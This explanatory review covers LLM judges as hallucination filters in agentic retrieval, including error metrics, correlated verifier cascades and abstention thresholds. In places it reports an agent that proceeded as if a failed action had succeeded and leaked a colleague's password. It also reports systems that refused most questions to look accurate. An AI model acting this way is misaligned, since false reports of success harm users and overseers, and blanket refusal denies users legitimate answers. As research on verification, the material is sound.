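# LLM judges as filters for hallucinated outputs in agentic retrieval: precision gains and failure modes

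## What an LLM judge does in a retrieval pipeline, and how to score it

A large language model (LLM) produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many research tools now use an agentic retrieval pipeline, in which an LLM chooses its own searches, reads the results over several steps and returns findings or an answer. The output sometimes contains hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that the retrieved sources do not support. To catch them, developers often add a judge, a language model that reads an output, usually with evidence, and accepts it, rejects it or abstains. Many papers call the judge a verifier. The generator is the model or agent whose output the judge checks.

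The generator and judge may be the same model (self-checking), two models from one developer's model family (same-family checking), or models from different families (cross-family checking). The choice matters because a judge with the same weakness as the generator can accept the generator's mistake (a shared error).

The early studies of LLM judges used models that are now old. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study. It found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured factual accuracy rather than preference. It split model-written biographies into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, and calculated the share that Wikipedia supports.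 SAFE, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, also splits text into claims but checks them with live Google searches instead of a fixed source. Self-RAG, from the same period, trained a small model to fetch passages, write, and grade both the passages and its own text, so the generator is also the judge.

### One request, and where errors enter

Suppose an analyst asks an agent for a short memo on how a retail chain did in its last reporting period. The agent plans a search, opens a few of the results, notes what it found, searches again with better terms and drafts the memo. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop of planning, searching and summarizing.

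An agent can fail before it has read anything useful, for example by searching news coverage and never opening the company's own filing. Every sentence in the memo may then match a page the agent read, but the memo still lacks the figure that matters. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find answers, to this early stage, before the agent has found a reliable search direction. On other benchmarks, failures come mainly from other stages.

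An agent that has opened the right filing can still copy the number from last year's column. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in its hand-labelled sample existed in the agent's own files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A test that only looked for the value somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

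The agent can also fill a gap with an invented detail. Zhan and colleagues tested six research agents and classed 10% to 15% of their claims as fabricated. Another 7% to 21% were supported by a retrieved document, but not by the one the agent cited. These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because most of the tasks were those that had caused the most hallucinations in two trial agents. An automated checker labelled the claims, so the figures also include its errors.

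Errors can also carry over from step to step, as when an agent records a wrong figure early and bases its next search on it. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists this accumulation as one of the ways agents differ from plain chatbots. Zhan and colleagues found that under 2% of planned steps built on an earlier hallucination. But in the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the run, long before a judge of the finished memo would start reading.

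### Where the judge sits

The earliest position is directly behind the search engine, where the judge decides which documents the generator gets to read. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MAIN-RAG*, built such a filter from three copies of one small model. A search component fetches up to twenty documents. The first copy drafts an answer from each document alone. The second copy, the judge, receives the document, the question and the draft answer together and must reply "Yes" or "No" on whether the document helps. The system then turns the probabilities behind that reply into a score:

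score = log p("Yes") − log p("No")

It averages the documents' scores for the question and drops every document that scores below the average. It passes the rest, from highest score to lowest, to the third copy, which writes the final answer.

On three question sets this raised accuracy by 1.0 to 6.3 percentage points over plain retrieval with the same model. Some of the gain comes from sorting the documents rather than filtering them. When Chang and colleagues put the best documents last, the accuracy of Mistral 7B on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, fell from 58.9% to 53.5%, below the 55.5% of plain retrieval. In the other five comparisons, the filter helped in either order. Because at least one document always scores at or above the average, the averaging rule can never reject a whole batch. In one published case, a question about the occupation of Arcangelo Ghisleri,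 the surviving documents shown were about other people named Arcangelo, and the final answer did not match the reference answer. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the design is of more lasting interest than the size of the gains.

Later in the pipeline, one model can split the draft into atomic claims for the judge to compare with evidence. Splitting helps because a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported facts, as Min and colleagues found in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. One verdict on such a sentence either throws out sound facts or lets bad ones through. Zhan and colleagues run the comparison in two rounds. Their checker first tests a claim in the report against the document it cites. If that fails, the checker searches everything the agent retrieved. The claim counts as misattributed if the checker finds support there, and as fabricated if it doesn't. Splitting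 can also introduce errors, since a claim that loses its condition ("in the last quarter") may turn from true to false. Zhan and colleagues therefore instruct their splitting model to keep conditions attached. They also instruct it to leave out speculative wording such as "may" or "likely", so hedged statements are never checked.

In the last position, the judge checks the final answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a problem and a proposed solution, reasons step by step and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Such a judge can compare the whole answer with the whole request. It can find that the memo covers the wrong period, which a check of single claims would miss if every claim were accurate. This matters because the agents whose plans Zhan and colleagues could inspect left between 4% and 28% of the users' restrictions unaddressed.

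Some evaluators judge single actions instead of text, and "hallucination" then has a different meaning. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to actions that do not fit the agent's instructions, its history or what is on its screen. In one case, an agent tried to open a chat with a colleague, failed, carried on as if it had succeeded and sent that colleague's password to somebody else. The definition excludes wrong clicks caused only by unfamiliarity with the software.

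### Support by a source, and truth in the world

A judge can compare an output only with the input it is given and with what it learned in training, so the meaning of its verdict depends on what the developer includes in that input.

| The judge receives | A verdict can establish | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer | Whether the answer fits the judge's own knowledge | Whether any source supports it |
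| The cited passage | Whether the citation supports the claim | Support elsewhere; errors in the passage |
| Everything the agent retrieved | Whether any retrieved text supports the claim | Documents the agent never found; errors in the sources |
| Its own search tools | Whether outside sources agree | Facts that the judge's own searches miss |

Extra evidence can greatly change a judge's verdicts. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be right in 14 of 20 trials with a plain prompt, and in 3 of 20 when it also had a reference solution. This was a tiny test of an old model, but it shows that a wrong answer in the prompt can mislead a judge even on a problem it can solve, since GPT-4 solved at least one of the problems when asked separately.

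A source can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. Min and colleagues deliberately measure whether a chosen source supports a claim, and they make no claim about global truth. In one of their examples, the search engine Perplexity wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia supported this, but a table in Wikipedia correctly listed only one award. A judge given only the sentence would have accepted the false claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues make the same reservation about their own checker, which traces reported numbers to an experiment's files. A successful trace shows where a number came from, but the experiment may still be unsound.

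The opposite case is a true statement without support. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sorts claims from memos like the analyst's into four groups:

- Verified: operating income of $4.5 billion, up 8.5%, matched the company's annual filing.
- Partially verified: the filing's count of customer transactions differed from the memo's 400.4 million, but too ambiguously for a confident refutation.
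- Unverified: nothing in the source bundle matched an average purchase of $89.11.
- Refuted: the memo stated that the company had not disclosed comparable sales growth, and the filing disclosed it.

The $89.11 figure may well be right, but it still counts as a hallucination under the definition above because the retrieved sources do not support it. Calling it "unverified" therefore does not mean it is false.

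Giving the judge its own search tools brings it closer to testing whether claims are true. The judge in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) looks up key statements in outside sources and labels them "Right", "Wrong" or "Unknown". Human labels for such claims also deserve some doubt, because people find this work hard. During a pilot for *DeepFact* (2026), annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of one branch of language-model research worked more slowly and made more errors on reports about a neighbouring branch, and a single claim could take hours.

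### What happens after a rejection

A rejection has no effect until the system acts on it. The simplest response is to remove the finding, but if the judge was wrong, this deletes correct information and nobody will notice the loss. The generator can instead revise the passage to address the judge's objection, though the new text may need its own check. Neither response helps much when the agent never found the relevant document, because the system then needs to search again.

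In retrying, the generator produces new answers until the judge accepts one. Lu and colleagues show that if the generator is sometimes right and can retry without limit, the expected accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. They call the difference between that share and the generator's unaided accuracy the verifier gain. In their experiments, they stopped after ten attempts and used the last answer if the judge had rejected all ten.

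A system can also abstain by reporting that it has no answer, but abstaining can make a weak system look accurate. Zhan and colleagues gave six agents 50 closed questions, half of which had no valid answer. The Salesforce agent answered none of the answerable questions correctly, yet it had the highest overall accuracy, 40%, because it declined 80% of all the questions.

Human review is the slowest response, but often the only safe one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues send a person every number that their checker cannot trace. Human annotators could trace 57% of such numbers in one sample and 72% in another, so automatic removal would have deleted more sound numbers than bad ones. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that look for hallucinated citations, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) also say that a person must check every flag.

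### Counting the outcomes

A judge can accept a correct output, reject a wrong one, accept a wrong one (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). For example, if a pipeline returns 1,000 findings, of which 100 are wrong, a judge might reject 70 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 correct ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 855 | 45 | 900 |
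| Wrong findings | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of outputs that are wrong before the judge acts | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| False-accept rate | Share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts | 30/100 = 30% |
| False-reject rate | Share of correct outputs that the judge rejects | 45/900 = 5% |
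| Output precision | Share of accepted outputs that are correct | 855/885 = 96.6% |
| Retained recall | Share of the generator's correct outputs that survive | 855/900 = 95% |
| Flag precision | Share of rejections that are real errors | 70/115 = 61% |
| Coverage | Share of cases that get a verdict or answer | 1,000/1,000 = 100% |

Output precision rises from 90% to 96.6%, a verifier gain of 6.6 points, so about 1 in 30 findings in the filtered list is wrong instead of 1 in 10. However, 45 of the 115 findings the judge rejects are correct. In practice, flags can be less accurate than this. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 284 of 606 flags were true hallucinations. Both precision figures also change with the base rate, even when the judge stays the same.

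Plain accuracy is a poor guide here. The judge in the example gives the right verdict on 92.5% of findings, but accepting every finding would score 90%. Retained recall is also limited, because it counts only correct findings that the generator produced and so ignores facts the agent never found. Min and colleagues note a related limit of FActScore, which is that a model can raise its score by writing less.

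"False positive" has two standard meanings, depending on which result counts as positive. Lu and colleagues count "correct" as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, which is 30% in the example. Kim and colleagues count "hallucinated" as positive, so their rate is the share of valid citations that a checker flags, which is 5% for the same judge. "Precision" likewise means output precision under the first convention and flag precision under the second. The "detection rate" in *HALLMARK* is the share of wrong entries that the checker catches, which is 100% minus the false-accept rate, or 70% in the example.

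How abstentions are counted can change the scores almost as much as the choice of judge. Kim and colleagues built a rule-based citation checker, bibtex-updater, that leaves some entries undecided. It caught 82.0% of the hallucinated citations when they counted undecided entries as accepted, and 99.2%, at 86% coverage, when they excluded those entries.

Most comparisons of judges show a trade-off between the two kinds of error. The strict checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues certified 85 numbers, only about a quarter of those it examined, and annotators could trace 78 of the 85 (92%). An LLM judge given the same evidence recovered more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

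All of these measures require independent labels as well as the judge's verdicts. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, ran two checkers over the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck, a small model for testing claims against documents, flagged 28.8% as unsupported, and an LLM judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%. Without independent labels, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from false rejects by MiniCheck and how much from false accepts by the LLM judge. The labels also depend on how hallucination is defined. Some checkers count a real paper cited with the wrong conference as a hallucination, while others treat it as a minor error. Kim and colleagues found that changing this rule changes which tool ranks first.

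## What probability theory predicts for one judge, several judges and judges that abstain

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating the probability of something unobserved, such as a finding being correct, from something observed, such as a verdict. It gives output precision and flag precision from the base rate and the judge's two error rates.

### One judge at three base rates

Let b be the base rate, a the false-accept rate and r the false-reject rate. A randomly chosen finding is correct and gets past the judge with probability (1 − b)(1 − r). It is wrong and gets past the judge with probability b × a. Output precision is therefore:

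output precision = (1 − b)(1 − r) / [(1 − b)(1 − r) + b × a]

The same reasoning about rejected findings gives:

flag precision = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + (1 − b) × r]

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 findings, varying only the base rate. It uses the judge from the earlier worked example, which accepts 30% of wrong findings and rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Base rate | Errors caught | Correct findings lost | Flag precision | Output precision |
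|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 93% | 76% (up from 50%) |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 61% | 96.6% (up from 90%) |
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 22% | 99.4% (up from 98%) |

In every row, the judge catches 70% of the errors and keeps 95% of the correct findings. But at a base rate of 50% it discards one correct finding for every 14 errors it catches, and at 2% it discards 3.5 correct findings for every error. At a base rate of about 6.7%, or one wrong finding in 15, it discards as many correct findings as it catches errors. Below that, most of this judge's flags are false alarms. Citation checkers face this problem because most references in an ordinary paper are genuine.

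A developer should therefore rely less on a judge's rejections as the generator gets better. When 2% of findings are wrong, automatic deletion removes 14 wrong findings and 49 correct ones. That may still be worthwhile if a wrong finding does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a missing correct one. This is plausible for drug doses but less so for a reading list.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. With 900 correct findings and 100 wrong ones, the odds that a finding is correct are 9 to 1. The judge accepts 95% of the correct findings and 30% of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. The new odds are 28.5 to 1, which is the 96.6% in the table. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, calls this multiplier the judge's likelihood ratio and uses it to build a general theory of combined checks. A judge with a ratio of 1 accepts correct and wrong findings at the same rate, so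 it adds nothing to precision even if it rejects half of what it reads. A judge with a ratio below 1 lowers precision, and reversing its verdicts would raise it.

For flags, the multiplier is (1 − a)/r, which is 0.70/0.05 = 14 here. A developer can use the two multipliers to decide which error rate to work on. At a base rate of 10%, halving the false-accept rate raises output precision from 96.6% to 98.3%, but halving the false-reject rate raises it only to 96.7%. Flag precision improves more from halving the false-reject rate, which raises it from 61% to 76%, than from halving the false-accept rate, which raises it to 65%.

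These calculations hold the judge's error rates fixed while the base rate changes, which is optimistic because better generators tend to make subtler mistakes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tested real models on grade-school mathematics and found that a fixed judge missed a larger share of the errors as the generator improved. If the base rate falls from 10% to 2% but the false-accept rate doubles to 60%, flag precision falls to 14% instead of 22%, and the judge raises output precision from 98% to only 98.7%.

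### What retrying does to precision

Aksu also works out how often retrying produces an accepted answer. If the judge accepts a share q of all attempts, then the chance of at least one acceptance in T attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)^T

When the same judge filters a generator that is right one time in five, it accepts 43% of the attempts. Retrying raises coverage, since three attempts produce an accepted answer 81% of the time and ten almost always do. But it doesn't raise precision, because the accepted answer is correct only 44% of the time regardless of how many attempts the system allows.

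That result assumes that every attempt has the same chance of being right. Real questions differ in difficulty, so retrying can reduce precision. Suppose the generator is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half. After one attempt per question, 76% of the accepted answers are correct. If the system retries without limit and the judge's verdicts vary between attempts, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, even those the generator always gets wrong. Precision then falls to 50%, the same as without a judge. The limit on attempts therefore affects precision, and a system that reaches the limit should abstain.

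### Several judges, if their mistakes were unrelated

A developer who wants higher precision can add more judges and return a finding only if all of them accept it. The simplest model assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, so one judge's acceptance of a wrong finding does not make the next judge any more likely to accept it. Each judge's acceptance then multiplies the odds that the finding is correct by that judge's likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 3.2, every two judges improve the odds about tenfold, so very high precision seems to require few judges. Aksu proves the general result that the number of judges needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds.

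The chain also loses more correct findings, because each one has to pass every judge. Majority voting avoids most of these losses. The table compares the two designs at a base rate of 10%, with three independent judges that have the same error rates as before.

| Design | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Output precision | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 5% | 96.6% | 61% |
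| Three judges, all must accept | 2.7% | 14.3% | 99.7% | 43% |
| Three judges, majority decides | 21.6% | 0.7% | 97.6% | 92% |

The chain gives the output with the fewest errors but discards one correct finding in seven. Majority voting discards very few correct findings but still lets through about a fifth of the errors. A developer who sends flags to human reviewers might well prefer the vote, since almost every flag would point to a real error.

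Both designs depend on judges making errors independently, which is doubtful. Judges built from one model, or trained on similar text, are likely to accept the same wrong answers. Aksu shows that shared causes of error can leave a majority vote with some error that adding voters cannot eliminate, but leaves open how partly correlated errors affect a chain.

### Why the surviving errors are the hard ones

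*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models that case by replacing the judge's single false-accept rate with a separate rate for each wrong answer. The rate is near zero for blatant errors and near one for subtle ones.

Suppose, for example, that a generator makes 1,000 errors, of which 750 are blatant and 250 are subtle. The judge accepts each blatant error with a probability of 10% and each subtle error with a probability of 90%. Its average false-accept rate is still 30%.

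- The first check lets through 75 blatant errors and 225 subtle ones, a total of 300.
- The second check lets through about 8 of the remaining blatant errors and 202 of the subtle ones, a total of 210.
- The third check lets through about 1 blatant error and 182 subtle ones, a total of 183.

Independent checks with the same average detection rate would have left 90 errors after the second check and 27 after the third. The first check removes 70% of the errors, but the second removes only 30% of those that remain, and the third 13%. Each check removes mostly the blatant errors, so the errors left for the next check are harder for the judge to detect.

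In general, if a wrong answer has a false-accept probability α, it passes k checks with probability α^k. Han averages this over all the generator's errors and calls the result m_k. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, then:

output precision after k checks = (1 − b) / [(1 − b) + b × m_k]

The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer measures how closely the verdicts are related. At 0 the checks are independent, and at 1 every wrong answer either passes all the checks or fails the first. Han works through a case in which half the answers are correct, the average false-accept rate is 30% and the correlation is 0.3.

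| Checks | Output precision if independent | Output precision if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The two models give the same result after one check, so a developer who has measured only a single judge cannot tell which one applies. In the correlated case, the independence model understates the share of wrong answers in the output by a factor of 20 after five checks and about 3,000 after ten. Extra checks still help in that case, but slowly. Going from five checks to ten cuts wrong answers from 4.7% of the output to 1.8%, whereas under independence it would cut them about 400-fold.

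Some errors may be invisible to the judge, so that it accepts them every time. These set a ceiling on precision. If s is the share of errors that no check ever catches, then even an endless chain reaches only:

(1 − b) / [(1 − b) + b × s]

If half the answers are correct and one error in ten is undetectable, filtering can raise precision to at most 91%. If 90% of the answers are correct and the same share of errors is undetectable, the maximum is 98.9%. A better generator therefore raises the maximum, as long as its remaining errors aren't harder to detect.

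### When another check does harm

In the correlated model so far, the judge never rejects a correct answer. Han drops this assumption and lets correct answers also vary in how likely they are to pass, since a judge may repeatedly reject correct answers with unusual wording. Another check then helps only if, among the remaining answers, correct ones are still more likely to pass than wrong ones.

That condition can fail. In Han's example, the judge accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, and half of the answers are correct. Very few correct answers are certain to pass, but a noticeable group of wrong answers passes nearly every time. Precision rises from 69.0% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to 75.1% after ten and 62.3% after twenty. The independence model predicts 98.2% after five checks and close to 100% after twenty.

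This judge rejects many correct answers, and a developer would probably notice the lost recall well before precision started to fall. Han's formulas imply that only 18% of correct answers survive five checks, and about 1% survive twenty. For a pipeline that returns findings, this loss is a stronger reason to stop checking early than the fall in precision. A pipeline that can generate new answers after each rejection is less affected, because Han treats its false rejections mainly as added time.

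Han also describes how to measure the correlation. A developer collects wrong answers from the generator and runs the judge on each of them twice. If the judge accepts 30% of them on a single pass, independent verdicts would mean that 9% pass twice. If 15.3% pass twice, the correlation is:

(0.153 − 0.30²) / (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.3

The wrong answers must come from the generator that the judge will check in use, because a judge can catch errors from other sources very well and still miss those that this generator tends to make. The ceiling is much harder to measure. Han simulated one judge that accepts a tenth of the errors every time and another that accepts the same tenth 97% of the time. Their ceilings are 91% and 100%, but with five verdicts per error their records looked almost the same. The difference became clear only at 50 verdicts per error.

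Han's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and all its tests use synthetic data. The tests show that the method can recover a correlation Han put into the data, but not how large the correlation is for any real generator and judge. The figure of 0.3 is an illustration. The selection effect itself needs little evidence because it follows whenever some errors are harder to spot than others.

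The practical lesson from the model is to make the judges more different from one another instead of adding more of the same, for example by changing the model family or giving the judge another source of evidence. This goes slightly beyond the mathematics, because the model treats all checks as interchangeable, which fits repeated runs of one judge much better than a panel of different ones. Han acknowledges this and regards the model as a first approximation for mixed panels.

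### Setting a threshold for abstention

A judge that abstains on hard cases can be more accurate on the rest. The difficulty is choosing how certain a verdict must be before the system uses it. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, choose the threshold from labelled data, in a way that also limits the error rate. Their judge checks short answers to factual questions without seeing the reference answer. For a judge with no search tool, the procedure has five steps:

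1. Collect questions, the generator's answers and a label for each answer that records whether it is correct.
2. Run the judge on every answer. It replies "True" or "False", and the system converts the probability p of "True" into an uncertainty score, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The score is zero if the judge puts all its probability on one reply and highest if it is split evenly.
3. Pick a possible threshold. Count the verdicts with uncertainty at or below it, and count how many of those are wrong.
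4. Calculate an upper limit for the true error rate from these two counts, using a standard formula called the Clopper–Pearson bound. At 95% confidence, the method gives a limit that is too low for at most one calibration sample in 20.
5. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most verdicts while its upper limit stays below the error rate that the user has chosen.

The upper limit accounts for chance variation in the labelled sample. If 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the upper limit is about 10.2%. Strict targets therefore require a lot of data. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the developer needs 59 accepted verdicts to certify an error rate of at most 5%, and 299 to certify at most 1%.

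Badshah and colleagues let the judge try again when it is uncertain. If the first verdict misses the threshold, the system searches the web with the original question, gives the judge the top three results and asks again. The second verdict has its own threshold, and the system chooses both thresholds together. If the judge is still too uncertain, it abstains and marks the case for human review.

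In one case, the generator was asked who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants* and answered Steve Carell. The judge, a larger model from the same family, accepted this and called it a well-documented fact. After a search, it named Johnny Depp and rejected the answer. But the search runs only if the first verdict looks uncertain, so a wrong verdict with a low uncertainty score stands without a search. The procedure limits the number of such verdicts but can't identify them.

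### What the bound covers, and what it costs

The bound limits the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong, counting both false accepts and false rejects. It doesn't directly limit the errors in the filtered output. Suppose 10% of a generator's answers are wrong and the judge confidently accepts everything. Then 10% of its verdicts are wrong, so with enough labelled data it would meet a 15% limit without removing any errors. A developer who cares about output precision should apply the same procedure to accepted answers alone.

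The guarantee also requires the labelled cases to be independent draws from the same population as the cases in use. A developer who changes the task, the generator or the judge has to recalibrate. The web can also change, so Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later for two of their four question sets. Many of the pages returned were different, but the average error rate with the old thresholds stayed below every target.

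The results also depend on how answers are labeled. The main experiments use a small language model to decide whether an answer matches the reference, so the bound limits disagreement with that model. When the researchers counted only exact text matches as correct, coverage at a 15% error limit on one question set fell from 56% to zero, with the same judge and the same answers. The judge had correctly accepted many answers worded differently from the reference, and those verdicts counted as errors under the stricter labels.

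In the experiments, two generators answered 2,000 questions from each of four sets, and four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters checked the answers. The researchers repeatedly split each set at random, using half to choose the thresholds and half to test them. The average error rate stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of generator, judge and question set. Coverage, the share of cases on which the judge returned a verdict, varied far more. The table gives coverage for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers. The last column uses a stricter calculation.

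| Question set | 5% error limit | 10% error limit | 20% error limit | 20% limit, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12% | 63% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 0% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 0% | 2% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 0% | 4% | 74% | 30% |

With a 20% error limit, a user gets verdicts on most cases, but with a 5% limit they get almost none and would have to send nearly everything to a person. Answers from a stronger generator were harder to judge. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several pages, the best judge gave verdicts on 86% of Qwen3-8B's answers at the 20% limit, but only 53% of those from the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

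The strict column in the table corrects a gap in the main method. The bound holds for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system tries many pairs and keeps the one that looks best, and some will look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a correction that restores the full guarantee but lowers coverage. At a 10% limit, coverage falls from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA. The higher figures are therefore supported by good test results but not by a strict proof. The correction is very cautious because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, so a less cautious method could probably keep more coverage.

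Qwen3-8B covered 74% of HotpotQA at the 20% limit with search and only 5% without it. Asking the judge a second time whether its own verdict was right raised coverage only from 5% to 7%, which fits the prediction that repeated checks by one judge add little. The paper attributes the gain from search to the retrieved evidence, but coverage reached 57% when the researchers used the search prompt and left the space for evidence empty. This suggests that much of the gain came from the different wording of the prompt.

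### Why an error rate needs its coverage beside it

The Salesforce agent looked accurate because it declined most questions, and an error rate can look low for the same reason. *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 0.0% on high-risk questions, such as those about health, law and finance. Its controller is a fixed calculation, not an LLM judge. It sits between an agent's stored memories and the generator, and combines three scores: how relevant the memories are, how well they agree with one another and how risky the topic is. If the combined score is too low, the system withholds the memories or declines to answer.

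The test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a memory store filled with both correct and incorrect answers. Refusals counted as safe. The comparison in the table used one generator and 200 questions, each asked twice. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of wrong answers among the questions the system answered.

| System | Refused | Hallucinated, all questions | Hallucinated, answered questions | Hallucinated, high-risk questions |
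|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memories | 38.0% | 15.5% | 25% | 11.0% |
| All memories supplied | 88.0% | 4.8% | 40% | 11.9% |
| Self-RAG, by prompting | 83.3% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.0% |
| Memory controller | 87.7% | 4.8% | 39% | 0.0% |

The controller refused almost nine in ten of the 400 questions, and about 19 of its roughly 49 answers were wrong. Its overall hallucination and refusal rates were practically the same as those of a system that passed every memory to the generator. The controller eliminated hallucinations on high-risk questions, which may be the right choice for medical advice. But the prompted version of Self-RAG, in which the model criticizes its own draft, also had none on those questions, refused slightly less often and gave far fewer wrong answers overall. Self-RAG needed about two model calls per question, whereas the controller's calculation takes a fraction of a millisecond.

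These figures are rough because an automatic comparison with the reference answers decided what counted as a hallucination. On a second set of questions, the hallucination rate for high-risk questions was 1.3% rather than zero, compared with 2.7% when the generator received every memory.

Under the scoring in the memory experiment, a system that refused every question would have had a perfect record. Aksu's definitions avoid this problem by measuring reliability only on the questions a system answers, reporting coverage separately and giving a system that never answers a reliability of zero.

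### Giving the judge's score to the agent

A threshold reduces the judge's score to a decision to accept, reject or abstain. The agent could instead see the scores while it is still working and use them to choose what to do next. *CalVerT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) gives the agent four numbers before each action. Two measure the generator's confidence by how strongly it answers "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct, and how often it gives the same answer when it tries again. The other two are the average and lowest scores from a version of MiniCheck, which splits the answer into claims and scores how well the retrieved text supports each one.

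The agent then commits to the answer, retrieves more text, refines the answer from the text it has, or splits the question into smaller ones. The prompt defines the numbers but sets no thresholds. Confidence and support are useful together because they call for different responses. A confident answer with no support suggests that the agent is relying on memory and should search, while strong support suggests that further searching would be a waste.

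Vinod and colleagues tested two mid-sized generators on 300 questions from each of four benchmarks, with and without the scores. They measured accuracy by F1, which here means the word overlap between an answer and the reference. On the three benchmarks that require several facts per question, the scores reduced the number of actions, and accuracy held steady or improved except for Mistral-24B on HotpotQA, which took 2.6 fewer turns per question but lost 2.7 points. On the fourth benchmark, which asks for single facts, the agent searched more often with the scores, and Qwen3-32B gained 4.7 points.

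Vinod and colleagues also tested their confidence score in five other published systems, where it replaced the existing rule for deciding when to search. On a sample of 100 questions, accuracy rose in four of the systems and stayed about the same in the fifth, which needed fewer searches. The test left out the scores from MiniCheck, so it supports using better confidence estimates more than it supports using a judge.

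Smaller models had trouble using the scores. Before this training, Qwen3-8B did worse with the scores in its prompt than without them. After reinforcement learning on 1,600 questions, it did 5.9 points better with the scores than an identically trained version without them, and a 30-billion-parameter model did 3.3 points better. The test had only 200 questions, so the 3.3-point gain could be chance.

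This design aims to lower the base rate of wrong answers in Bayes' rule before the final check, so its gain should add to that of a judge at the end. But Han's argument about survivors also applies here. An agent that keeps refining its answer until MiniCheck scores it highly is also selecting for any errors that MiniCheck can't detect. A final check by the same model would then reveal very little. *CalVerT* doesn't report the false-accept rates that would show how strong this effect is.

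In this design, the agent also commits as soon as it has one sufficient answer, which matters for research agents. Vinod and colleagues say that this suits questions with a single answer but fails when the task is to find every relevant item.

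## Experiments that pair generators with judges: how often they share errors

Han's model describes how correlated errors would affect a chain of judges, but not how often real generators and judges share errors. To measure that, researchers have many models answer the same questions and then have many models judge the answers. If a judge accepts an unusual number of one generator's mistakes, this design helps show whether the judge is lenient with every generator, that generator's mistakes are hard for any judge to spot, or the two models share a weakness.

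Most of these experiments used mathematics or closed questions, which have a single known answer, and the judge rarely had a source to consult.

### Self-checking, same-family checking and cross-family checking

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks: school and competition mathematics, two kinds of logic puzzle, matrix multiplication, commonsense questions and three tests of academic knowledge. The main comparison covers 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. They averaged each judge's results separately for its own answers, answers from other models in its family and answers from other families.

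The verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest across families. The difference comes mainly from false accepts. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. These models still tended to be more accurate judges, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the increase in false accepts.

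Training models to reason had a similar effect. It improved the problem-solving accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models by 8.2% and of the Qwen3 models by 35.4%. In both families it also raised the false-accept rate of self-checking and reduced the gain from it, while cross-family checking improved.

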